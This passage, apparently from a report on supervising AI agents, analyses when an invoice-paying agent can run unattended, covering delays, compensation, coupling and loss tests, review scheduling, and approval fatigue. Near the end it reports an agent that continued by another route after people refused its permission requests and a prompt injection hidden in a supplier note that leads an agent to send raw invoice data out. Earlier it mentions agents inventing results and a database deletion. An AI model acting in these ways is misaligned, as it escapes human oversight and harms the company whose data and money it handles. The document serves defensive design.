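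Cordon cannot hold back effects that it cannot observe, such as those from unsupported plugins, services that change while the agent is using them, or tools with hidden side effects. It blocks some of these calls and only records others for later audit or compensation. If the invoice agent paid through a browser plugin that Cordon did not support, the payment might go through before any check. Cordon also cannot recall an action after releasing it. If it crashes after sending a payment, it resends the payment only if there is evidence that the first attempt failed. Otherwise it marks the payment for audit or compensation.

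### Drafts, soft deletion and timed release

Some delays need no special system. An agent that can draft emails but not send them cannot email the wrong supplier by itself. With soft deletion, a service hides deleted data and erases it only after a set period, such as 30 days. If the Railway command that deleted the PocketOS database had worked this way, PocketOS could have restored its bookings in minutes. With timed release, a payment goes out at a set time, and the payer can cancel it before then.

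A delay helps only if a person or program checks for errors before the delay ends. Holding each payment for a day would not catch the misread digit if the first sign of trouble is a complaint from the supplier three weeks later. It would help if a program compared the held payments each night with a copy of the supplier record made before that day's runs. The company could then cancel every affected payment, even if the fault had spread to all 200 of the day's invoices.

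Delaying a payment often does little harm because many invoices are not due for weeks, though the company may lose a discount for paying early. Information can also go out of date during the delay. A supplier might close its old account while a payment is waiting, so the gate should check the payment again just before releasing it. Soft deletion uses extra storage and is unsuitable for personal data that the company must erase immediately.

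### When compensation fails or comes too late

A compensating action is itself a request to an outside system, so it can fail or happen twice. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction Pattern* recommends making each compensating step idempotent, so that it is safe to repeat after a failure. Timing can also defeat compensation, as in arc42's example of a payment that times out, is refunded, and then goes through. Some compensations never succeed, and in arc42's account, these cases go to a human operator. A company that makes 200 payments a day, sends one in 1,000 to the wrong account, and recovers the money nine times out of ten would permanently lose about five payments over 250 working days.

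Mohammadi and colleagues tested several recovery methods on 30 retail tasks from τ-bench, with a 30% chance of a fault in each tool call. Atomix, which combines compensation with retries and protection against duplicates, finished 57% of the tasks without leaving duplicates or other unwanted effects. A saga-style method that relied on compensation did so for at most 7%, and a method that replayed the run from checkpoints did so for 53%, which was not significantly different from Atomix. The gap between Atomix and the saga-style method would probably be smaller in normal use, because the researchers deliberately chose an extreme fault rate and used their own simplified version of the saga method.

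Other people and programs may also act on an effect before anyone reverses it. Each step of a saga is visible as soon as it finishes, and compensation deliberately leaves later work by others in place. This is usually sensible, because most of that work is correct. But if three other runs have already paid the wrong account, correcting the supplier record doesn't reverse those payments, and the company has to find and recover each one separately.

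Holding effects back avoids this problem, but the agent has to continue without the outside system's real response. When an agent sends an email through Atomix, it gets an artificial reply saying the message is "queued". In a test with 1,000 emails, half of them invalid, Atomix released all the valid ones and none of the invalid ones. This depended on the software having classified sending an email as irreversible. The artificial reply does no harm if the email is the last step. After a payment, though, later steps may need the bank's confirmation number or notice that the bank has rejected the transfer. An agent that took "queued" to mean "paid" would close the ledger entry too early.

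One solution is to release the effects in stages, so that the agent sees the bank's real answer before it continues, but the payment is then final while later steps can still fail. Releasing everything together can still leave the work half done, because the bank may accept the payment while the email service rejects the message. Mohammadi and colleagues note that no software above the two services can make them succeed or fail together. Some work also cannot be held back until the end. For example, an agent that has to agree a new delivery date with a supplier by email must send each message and read the reply before it knows what to write next.

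## How to tell whether a workflow is too coupled to run unattended

After a company has reordered its invoice workflow, added gates and narrowed the agent's permissions, it still has to decide whether to let the agent run unattended overnight. It can diagram how the steps depend on one another, record five facts about each link, and apply two tests, one based on time and the other on money. The tests are a way to reason about coupling, not an established standard.

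### Drawing the workflow as a graph

The drawing takes four steps:

1. Draw a box for each step of the workflow.
2. Draw a box for everything the steps share with each other or with other work, such as databases, files, logins, usage allowances, standing approvals and outside services.
3. Draw an arrow from one box to another if an error in the first could make the second wrong, late or unsafe.
4. Compare the drawing with the logs of some real runs, and add every read or write that is missing.

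The original list of eight invoice steps looks like a chain with seven arrows. Adding the supplier record to the drawing also adds arrows to every other run that pays the same supplier.

The logs may also be incomplete. Tools can act outside the part of the system that a company monitors, according to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by Australia's cyber security agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, and its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

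Other methods begin with a similar map. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, recommends taint tracing, in which a company maps all its workflows to see where untrusted data could travel. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a report for Australia's Gradient Institute, advises breaking a typical workflow down to find the dependencies between agents, and looking for single points of failure, such as an essential task that only one agent can do.

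### Recording what each link does

For each arrow, the company records what passes along it, how soon it takes effect, who else uses it, whether the effect can be undone, and how someone would notice an error. This table covers the main links in the original workflow, in which a run takes a few minutes and the agent can edit the supplier record:

| Link | What passes | Takes effect | Who else uses it | Can it be undone? | How an error would be noticed | Rules out unattended action? |
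|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 2 → steps 3 to 5 | Amount and account number | In seconds | Nobody | Yes | A wrong amount fails the match with the purchase order, but a wrong account number does not | No |
| Purchase orders → step 3 | Goods, quantities, prices | In seconds | Buyers and other runs | Yes | The invoice and the order differ | No |
| Step 4 → supplier record → other runs | Account number | At once | Every run that pays this supplier | Only until a run pays the new account | The supplier complains three weeks later | **Yes** |
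| Step 5 → step 6 | Payment instructions | In minutes | Nobody | Yes, until release | No check exists | No |
| Step 6 → bank | Money | In minutes | Whoever owns the account | Only if the bank recovers it | The supplier complains three weeks later | **Yes** |
| Bank login → payment runs | Access to the bank | At once | All payment runs | Yes, the bank can unlock it | Payments stop | No |
| Step 7 → supplier | A message | At once | The supplier's staff | No | The supplier asks where the money is | No |
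| Step 8 → ledger | "Settled" | At once | Accountants | Yes | Accountants compare the ledger with the supplier's statement | No |

The two marked links rule out unattended action because an error could cause a large, lasting loss before anyone noticed it. The message in step 7 cannot be undone either, but a mistaken "payment is on its way" usually does little harm. A locked bank login stops every payment run, but the problem is obvious and the company can fix it with a phone call.

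The supplier record is the easiest link to misjudge, because the change looks reversible to anyone who ignores the column for other users.

If nobody can fill in a cell, the company should assume the worst answer. This will happen most often with outside services, because a company can rarely see how they work inside.

### The time test

Let D be the time it takes to notice an error, I the time it takes to intervene, and E the time the error needs to reach an irreversible effect. The workflow passes the time test for that error if

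D + I < E

The original workflow fails the test by a wide margin, because the misread digit reaches the bank within minutes and the first sign of trouble is a complaint three weeks later.

Suppose the company now holds all payments until 6 a.m. the next day. At 2 a.m., a program spends ten minutes comparing them with a protected copy of the supplier record. If the program can suspend a suspicious payment itself, the workflow passes with almost four hours to spare. The workflow fails if the program can only email an accountant who starts work at 9 a.m., even though it detected the error before the payments went out. In an unattended run, software usually has to intervene as well as detect errors.

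E is the time along the fastest route through the graph, which may run through other work. Suppose an invoice with a misread account number isn't due for 30 days. If the agent has already updated the supplier record with that number, another run could pay an urgent invoice from the same supplier ten minutes later, so E is ten minutes.

A cautious company would run this test with the slowest detection time it has seen, or one that only 1% of errors exceed, because average times are not enough. If the company notices most errors within an hour but one in 20 takes three days, a one-day hold still lets that one error in 20 through. For errors that nothing in the workflow would reveal, D has no upper limit and the workflow always fails the test.

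The company can measure D and I by planting errors in a test copy of the workflow. Reid and colleagues propose a related measure, "time to discovery". Testers show a manager the strange plans that a faulty system has produced and time how long the manager takes to trace them to the one wrong figure. Part of the time to discovery counts toward I, since somebody who knows that a payment is wrong may still have to find out which other payments are affected. Rehearsing the response can shorten I. In October 2026, US agencies published ten voluntary practices for preparing for, detecting and recovering from AI agent incidents (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*).

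Several agencies describe the problem behind the time test but don't frame it as a comparison. IMDA warns that agents can act too quickly for anyone to stop an unauthorised action before it does harm. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) makes a similar point about actions that happen faster than people can review them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. In the PocketOS case, a single request deleted the database before any reviewer could have reacted.

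The time test roughly measures what Perrow called tight coupling. It measures his other dimension, complex interactions, less well because it covers only the links between steps that someone has identified.

### The loss test

Some links fail the time test but carry so little risk that supervision would be a waste of money. The loss test compares the expected loss from an unattended run with the cost of supervising it. If p is the probability that a run contains a harmful error that the automatic checks miss, L the loss from such an error and c the cost of supervision, then supervision is worth considering when

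p × L > c

Suppose the agent puts a wrong account number in the supplier record while handling an invoice for $10,000. Before the supplier complains, four other runs each pay $10,000 to the same account. The bank recovers nothing, so L is $50,000. If this happens in 0.2% of runs, the expected loss is $100 a run. A $5 review is well worth it, even if the reviewer misses half the errors.

Four fifths of that loss comes from the shared record. If the company removes the agent's permission to edit bank details, a wrong number can affect only one payment, and the expected loss falls to $20. If the company also adds a gate that checks the account's owner with the bank, and the gate catches 90% of the remaining errors, the expected loss falls to $2. False alarms would add about 10 cents if the gate stops 2% of correct invoices and each takes $5 of staff time to clear. By this test, the company could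 then let the agent pay invoices of this size unattended.

Larger invoices could still need a review. With an error rate of 0.02%, the expected loss on a $25,000 invoice is $5, so the company might set its limit for unattended payments at $25,000.

The average loss also does not show how much damage a single loss could do. A $2 million loss once in a million runs averages $2 a run, which is less than the cost of a $5 review. A small company that could not survive losing $2 million should not accept the risk because the average is low. It also needs a limit on the largest loss that one fault can cause.

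### Rare errors that trials miss

The loss test depends heavily on p, which is hard to measure when it is small. If the true rate is 0.2%, a trial of 300 invoices has a 55% chance of showing no harmful errors. A company that relied on that result would estimate its expected loss at zero instead of $100 a run.

After n runs without a harmful error, the company can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3/n. With L at $50,000, this gives:

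| Runs without a harmful error | Highest plausible error rate | Highest plausible expected loss per run |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | $500 |
| 1,500 | 0.2% | $100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | $50 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | $5 |

To show that a $5 review is not worth its cost, the company would need about 30,000 runs without a harmful error. At 200 invoices a day, this would take 150 working days. The company also has to wait before counting a run as error-free, because a wrong payment may go unnoticed for three weeks. If it switches models halfway through, the earlier runs may no longer be good evidence.

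Rarer, larger losses are even harder to measure. Suppose the workflow also corrupts the record of the company's biggest supplier in one run in 10,000, costing $2 million each time. That adds $200 a run to the expected loss, twice as much as all the other errors together, but a trial of 1,000 invoices has a 90% chance of missing the error. IMDA recommends testing at scale and under varied conditions to find such rare, high-impact behaviour, but does not say how many tests are enough.

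Injecting faults gives an estimate sooner. If the agent misreads an account number on 1% of invoices, the company would need 100,000 invoices to see 1,000 misreadings. It could instead plant 1,000 wrong numbers in a test copy. If the gates missed two of them, the estimated rate of uncaught misreadings would be 1% × 0.2%, or one in 50,000 invoices. This estimate is rough because it rests on two misses, and it leaves out any fault that nobody thought to plant.

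You can estimate L with the same method. Reid and colleagues describe a manufacturer whose forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" in a chart as "105K". Other agents then order materials, book overtime and hire trucks for ten times the real demand. Reid and colleagues suggest planting this error in a simulation and adding up the extra costs to calculate what they call the financial amplification factor. In the invoice example, an error in a $10,000 payment leads to a $50,000 loss, so the factor is five.

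Capping L is often easier than showing that p is small. IMDA describes a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong. Before each monthly run, the human resources director sets a maximum for the total bank transfer, equal to base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware blocks any action beyond the agent's authority. The agent could still pay the wrong amount within the cap, but the company knows the most that one run can transfer, without having to estimate how often the agent fails.

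### What published guidance requires

None of the main guidance documents sets a numerical threshold for running an agent unattended. They largely agree on what to look at, but differ in how much weight they give to reversibility and to links between systems.

Singapore's IMDA published the first version of its framework in January 2026 and revised it in May after comments from more than 60 companies. The revision added system complexity as a factor that makes failures more likely, for example when several agents make decisions together or the system has feedback loops. IMDA also tells organisations to consider how many business processes rely on an agent and how critical those processes are, which is similar to the table's column for other users.

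The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say in their guidance that "tightly coupled, interdependent components" make failures of the whole system more likely. In one of their scenarios, a small flaw causes planning, retrieval and execution agents to keep handing unclear tasks to one another until the system runs short of resources. Some parts then fail, agents invent results, and later agents accept these as true. They recommend System Theoretic Process Analysis, a safety engineering method that looks for risks in the interactions between parts as well as in the parts themselves.

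Reid and colleagues give the most detailed advice on how errors spread, and summarise the problem as "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection". Their methods for cascading failures measure the size of the damage and how easily someone can trace it, but do not classify actions by whether they can be undone. Reid and colleagues also leave each organisation to decide what risk is acceptable, because that depends on how the system is used.

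The government guidance gives more weight to reversibility. IMDA treats it as one of the factors that determine how severe a failure would be, and notes that a change may be hard to reverse once it has created an obligation, such as a contract. It recommends human approval for irreversible actions, such as payments, permanent deletions and outgoing messages. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends classifying each action by its impact, likelihood and reversibility, and says the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

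The existing limits are qualitative. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which seems to exclude an agent that pays suppliers unattended. DIGIT reports that the NCSC considers an agent not ready for deployment if the organisation cannot "understand, monitor or contain" its actions. IMDA tells organisations to judge for themselves whether the remaining risk is tolerable. The NCSC described the practical advice it published on 20 August 2026 as interim, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, so the UK advice may change.

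The agencies are stricter about payments than the loss test is. At an error rate of 0.2%, a $20 payment has an expected loss of 4 cents, too little to justify a $5 review. The difference may be smaller in practice, because IMDA also describes setups where an agent needs approval only for payments above a set amount. A single threshold for all companies would be hard to justify, since the same error might cost one company $20 and another $2 million. But without one, two companies can follow the same guidance and reach opposite decisions about the same workflow.

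The most concrete procedure in the Singapore framework comes from Dayos, a company that automates office work. Before letting an agent handle its internal IT requests, Dayos scored every type of request on how severe a mistake would be, whether the action could be undone, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The scores produced three tiers:

| Tier | Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
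|---|---|---|---|
| Low severity, fully reversible | 60% | Password resets, access requests | Act without an engineer, with biweekly audits |
| Moderate severity, partly reversible | 30% | Corrections to how systems exchange data | Propose a fix for an engineer to approve |
| High severity, hard to reverse | 10% | Security changes, new versions of live software | Nothing |

This is a sensible way to sort requests, but Dayos's three questions do not cover who else relies on the result or how quickly an error spreads. For example, if the agent gives access to the wrong person, the company can withdraw it, but that person may already have copied confidential files. If the first check is an audit several days later, the action fails the time test even though it is in the fully reversible tier. The user who made the request confirms the agent's proposal first, but this does not stop a dishonest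 user.

### How often agents take irreversible actions

Most actions that agents take today appear to be reversible. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to classify 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through the company's public interface. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. The 73% is probably too high, because Claude sometimes saw human involvement where checks found none.

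These figures are per call, not per run. If irreversible calls were spread evenly, a run of 100 calls would have a 55% chance of including at least one. They are probably concentrated in certain kinds of work, which would lower the share of affected runs. Anthropic could not link the calls into runs, so the actual share is unknown. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where an agent may edit files many times in a row. If an invoice workflow made 40 calls per run, including one payment and one message, only 5% of its calls would be irreversible, but every run would contain irreversible actions.

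Calls can also look safer than they are when judged one at a time, as with an update to a shared supplier record. But some of the risky calls in the sample were probably simulations or security tests. The figures come from a single provider in late 2025 and early 2026, so current use may differ.

Human involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. If complex tasks also tend to have more links between steps, people are less often involved in the workflows where an error has more ways to spread. The 0.8% figure therefore doesn't justify skipping the table for a particular workflow.

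### When splitting a workflow makes it worse

A company whose workflow fails the tests may want to loosen it by dividing the work among several agents. Official guidance partly encourages this. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends separate agents for different functions, with strict controls on what passes between them. In its advice on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, IMDA prefers several agents with narrow rules to one "all-powerful" agent. An agent that only reads invoices needs no access to the bank, so a mistake or an attack at that stage can do less damage.

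But splitting a workflow among agents can also make the results worse, especially when each step relies on the one before. In Kim and colleagues' sequential crafting task, every kind of team did worse than a single agent. Each hand-off adds another dependency, and the next agent may not receive a detail it needs. IMDA acknowledges that adding agents makes a system less predictable.

Whether the split is worthwhile depends on how much a harmful error would cost. Suppose that splitting the invoice agent in two cuts the rate of uncaught harmful errors from 0.2% to 0.1%, but also lowers the share of invoices completed without help from 92% to 82%. If staff need $20 worth of time to finish each remaining invoice, the split adds an average of $2 per invoice. When a harmful error costs $50,000, the split prevents an average of $50 in losses per invoice, so it is worthwhile. When an error costs $1,000,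 the split prevents only $1 in losses per invoice, so a single agent is better.

The company can often loosen the coupling without dividing the agent's reasoning. It can make bank details read-only, add an overnight delay and let only the harness release money. These changes remove or slow the dangerous links, while one agent still does the rest with all the information in view. If the company still wants several agents, it can compare them with a single agent on the same invoices, as Reid and colleagues recommend, to find out whether coordination improves the work.

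## Where a person should check or approve

A company that decides not to run a workflow unattended must choose where a person reviews the work. Each review takes time, which is a reason to have few of them. But a late review can mean redoing more steps, and a review after an irreversible action cannot prevent that action.

### One review at the end of a chain

In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, the economists Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) model the choice between frequent reviews and more rework. In their model, a person can do a step by hand, or AI can do it and a person checks the result. AI can also do what they call a chain of steps, where each result goes straight into the next step and a person checks only the last result. If that result is wrong, the AI repeats the whole chain until it gets the result right.

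Let t be the time a person spends on each attempt, and q₁ to qₙ the chances that the individual steps succeed. The whole chain succeeds with probability q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ, so the expected time is t divided by that product.

Suppose there are three steps with the same chance of success, q, and each review takes 10 minutes. One review at the end then costs an expected 10/q³ minutes, and three separate reviews cost 30/q. The company could also review only after steps 2 and 3, which costs 10/q² + 10/q:

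| Success rate per step (q) | One review at the end | Reviews after steps 2 and 3 | A review after every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 14 minutes | 23 minutes | 33 minutes |
| 0.58 | 51 minutes | 47 minutes | 52 minutes |
| 0.5 | 80 minutes | 60 minutes | 60 minutes |

A single review and three separate reviews break even when q² = 1/3, which is a success rate q of about 0.58. Near that rate, two reviews cost less than one or three.

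In an eight-step workflow, one review at the end and a review after every step take the same total time if each step has a success rate of about 0.74. Above that rate, the single review takes less time. For an invoice agent that is 99% accurate per step, one review at the end would take about 11 minutes per invoice, and reviewing after every step would take about 81 minutes.

In the model, giving AI a step that a person could do faster can still shorten the whole workflow. Suppose a person could do the middle of three steps by hand in 8 minutes, while having AI do it and checking the result would take 11. Doing it by hand would split the chain, so the first and last steps would need separate reviews and the workflow would take 30 minutes. Leaving all three steps to the AI would take 14.

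If firms save time this way, the steps they give to AI should tend to be next to each other. Demirer and colleagues tested this with task lists for 872 US occupations and data on which tasks people used Claude for. A language model put each occupation's tasks in a plausible order. Runs of neighbouring AI tasks averaged 1.45 tasks, longer than when the researchers shuffled the order. A task was also 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to involve AI if the task just before or after it did, after controls for the type of occupation or activity.

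This modestly supports the model. The researchers do not claim that one AI task causes the next, and an average of 1.45 means most runs contained a single task. The data also don't show whether people checked the results between neighbouring tasks, and such checks are the part of the model that matters most for unattended work.

### When a failed attempt does harm

The chain model assumes that the reviewer recognises every bad result and that a failed attempt only wastes time. It also assumes that each new attempt succeeds or fails independently of earlier ones, which may be wrong if the agent misreads the same poor scan each time.

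The assumption that failure is harmless no longer holds when a chain releases a payment partway through. Suppose the agent prepares a payment, releases it and closes the ledger entry, and a person checks only the closed entry. If each step succeeds 99.9% of the time, a single review takes about 10 minutes, compared with 30 for three reviews, so it is clearly the better choice under the model. But about 0.3% of attempts fail, and if each failure loses a $10,000 payment, the expected loss is $30 per invoice, which the model leaves out. Repeating the chain could also send the money a second time.

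The company can avoid this by ending the chain before the release. A person reviews the prepared payment, and the harness then releases exactly what that person approved. The review still takes 10 minutes, but a failed attempt now wastes only time, as assumed in the model. In the original eight-step workflow, the single review that takes the least time overall would come after step 8, two steps after the money has gone out.

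### Confirm, diagnose, correct and redo

People who find a mistake don't usually make the agent start again from the beginning. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, watched eight people supervise agents on five tasks each, such as planning a trip or turning scanned invoices into a spreadsheet. Most people followed the same pattern:

1. They confirmed whether the result was what they wanted.
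2. If it was wrong, they diagnosed the problem by going through the agent's steps from the start until they found the first bad one.
3. They corrected that step by telling the agent what to change.
4. They waited while the agent redid the work from that step onwards.

Zhou and colleagues turned this pattern into a model that chooses when to ask for a review. Suppose the user has verified everything up to step i, and the next review comes after step j. The expected time to finish the task is

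T(i, j) = C + P₀ × R(j) + Σ Pₘ × [Dₘ + Fₘ + Aₘ + R(m − 1)]

where:

- C is the time the user needs to confirm the result at step j.
- P₀ is the chance that every step since i was right.
- Pₘ is the chance that the first error was at step m. The sum covers every step from i + 1 to j.
- Dₘ is the time to diagnose the error by inspecting each step from i + 1 to m, Fₘ the time to correct it, and Aₘ the time the agent needs to redo steps m to j.
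- R(j) is the shortest expected time to finish from step j once the user has verified it. After an error at step m, the user has verified only the steps before it, so the remaining time is R(m − 1).

Dynamic programming, a method that solves a large problem by reusing the answers to smaller ones, finds the best review points. It starts from the end of the task, where there is always a review, and works backwards. In one five-step example, the steps have success rates of 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85%, and confirming, inspecting or redoing a step each takes one unit of time. Once the user has verified step 1, the best remaining review points are after steps 2, 3 and 5.

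Zhou and colleagues tested the model with 48 people, who supervised a simulated agent as it filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. The tasks had 8 to 16 steps, and the agent's assumed accuracy was 87.5% to 93% per step. Each person did each kind of task twice, once with reviews at the points the model chose and once with a single review at the end. Both versions contained an error in the same place.

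With the model's review points, the average task took 228.86 seconds instead of 264.70, a reduction of 13.54%. Tasks were about 29% faster when the error came early and only about 2% faster when it came in the middle, but the extra reviews made them 4.5% slower when it came late. Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred the intermediate reviews.

The average probably overstates the saving in ordinary use. At the assumed accuracies, roughly a third of runs would contain no error, and extra reviews would only slow these down. The participants also never tried a simpler schedule, such as a review every four steps, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the model's choice of review points.

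Like the chain model, this one counts only time and assumes the agent can redo any work it gets wrong. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding other factors, such as money, and studying mandatory reviews for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is. The invoice agent, for example, would have a mandatory review before certain payments go out, and the model could then schedule any other reviews around it.

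### How well people find errors

Reviewers often fail to recognise a bad result. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The participants supervised or checked Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent that shows a trace of its steps with explanations and screenshots.

In the first study, participants used the agent to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 final answers were wrong. The most common error, in six runs, was that the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three people noticed, and none of them reached the correct answer.

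The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished run. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognised this 39% of the time with a flowchart of its steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the three formats, so the ranking is uncertain. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable. A flowchart of the invoice run would look reasonable too, because all eight steps appear to succeed.

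For the third study, the researchers built an interface around the list of requirements and assumptions and linked each item to the trace. People who correctly rejected a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average, compared with 271 with the ordinary trace. Overall accuracy rose only slightly, from 72.9% to 77.1%. The published figures imply that participants rejected 13 of 24 wrong answers with each interface, so the gain came entirely from accepting more correct answers. Those who accepted a wrong answer were more confident with the new interface (4.8 versus 3.6 on a seven-point scale).

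If reviewers catch only about half of wrong results, a final review gives much less protection than it does in the chain model. With three steps at q = 0.9, 27% of first attempts are wrong. A reviewer who accepts every correct result and misses half of the wrong ones would eventually accept a wrong result for about 16% of tasks.

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced a defect. They readily noticed defects that made a check fail, but often missed defects that passed the available checks, and were often highly confident when they missed them. Some ran only generic checks that could not have exposed the problem, and others saw evidence of it but misinterpreted it. The misread digit is also a defect that passes the available checks.

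All of these studies are small, and the participants checked work that researchers had given them. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes this as a wider gap in the field because most experiments use artificial tasks. An accountant might do better than these participants if they know the suppliers, or worse if they are checking the 150th correct invoice of the day.

### Approving without reading

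Many agents ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. People who see many requests tend to stop reading them, which is known as approval fatigue. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. That doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests are probably safe. But Anthropic commissioned an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among the ordinary requests, and only 143 of them (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

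An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the classifier the default, so it had a reason to favor the classifier. The testers also had nothing of their own at risk in the test environment, which may have made them less careful. Anthropic still recommends that a person review high-stakes changes to live systems.

A survey of 203 developers who use coding agents also suggests that people approve actions too easily (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026, *From Delegation to Action Approval*). Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems did this more often than those who did not, so awareness of the risk does not seem to be enough to prevent it. The sample was not representative,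 and respondents may have misjudged their own habits.

Some of these approvals lead to damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a short setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any code.

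If the invoice agent asked for approval at every step, 200 invoices would produce 1,600 requests a day. At 20 seconds each, they would take almost nine hours. There are several ways to reduce the number, and *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares what they give up:

- A person can approve the agent's plan once instead of each step. People seem to read plans more carefully, since Claude Code users reject 39% of them. But the plan for an invoice run would not contain the account number, because the agent has not read it yet.
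- A sandbox can allow everything inside its boundary without asking. Anthropic reports that this cut the number of requests in Claude Code by 84%. It works only if the boundary is set up correctly, and a real payment has to cross it.
- A user can choose to always allow a type of action. This removes the most requests, but a permission to pay one supplier may also cover payments that nobody intended.

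Automatic gates can handle more of the routine decisions, but users need some control over them. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of permission systems, found that commercial agents often offer only one alternative to constant permission requests, a language model that approves actions by rules users can barely influence. A company that builds its own invoice workflow can set the rules itself, for example by asking a person only about unusually large payments and the few invoices a day whose account number differs from the supplier record.

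The loss test gives an idea of how much a reviewer's attention matters. The original workflow has an expected loss of $100 a run, so a reviewer who catches 5% of the errors, as the testers did late in a session, saves $5 a run, just enough to cover a $5 review.

### Approval before an irreversible action

A review after the run can correct work that the agent can redo, and it can reveal a fault that would affect later runs. For example, an accountant who compares a sample of settled invoices with the suppliers' own statements each week may discover the wrong account number and stop further payments to it. But the money already sent may still be lost, and only an approval before step 6 can prevent that.

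*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people cannot reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone, so they need to supervise the agent while it works. Because attention fades quickly, such supervision seems realistic only for a few decisions, and the person needs enough information to make them.

A request can look harmless by itself even when the run as a whole does something the user has forbidden. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user tells an agent to send an outside auditor only summary totals from invoices. The agent reads a supplier's note that contains hidden malicious instructions, copies the raw invoice data into a file, and then asks to send the file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, and nothing in the request shows where the file's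 contents came from.

Hossain and colleagues tested what information helps people reject such requests. They assigned 80 volunteers to four versions of an approval screen, and each person judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
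| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The exact details, the user's original restriction and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of the action's overall effect linked to the evidence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The benefit of organising it around the overall effect is less certain. After statistical adjustment, the screen organised this way reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. In cases that depended on a link across several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either screen.

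With the best screen, people still approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests, even though they knew the user's restriction and saw only 12 requests. In a real invoice workflow, unsafe requests would be much rarer, so people might pay less attention. Human approval should supplement the automatic gate before the payment, not replace it.

For the payment with the misread digit, a useful request would say that the company is about to send $10,000 to an account it has never paid before, and that the number differs from the one on file. Next to this it would show:

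- the part of the scanned invoice that contains the account number;
- the number in a copy of the supplier record from before the run;
- the bank's answer about who owns the account, or a note that no such check was possible;
- the purchase order, with the goods and the price;
- any assumption the agent made, such as that the supplier has changed banks.

The harness should collect these facts from the original sources, because the agent's summary may repeat its mistake. It should not use the current supplier record, because the agent has already overwritten it.

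Someone reviewing finished work needs the same sources, the original task, and a list of anything the agent looked for but did not find. The reviewer also needs evidence of the outcome besides the agent's own report, such as the bank's record of the payment or the supplier's confirmation.

An approval should cover only the exact payment shown, so if the account number changes afterwards, the harness has to cancel the approval and ask again. If the approver rejects a payment, the harness should block every other way of paying that invoice until a person has settled which account is right. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle permission requests, one interviewee refused several requests, but the agent carried on by another route.
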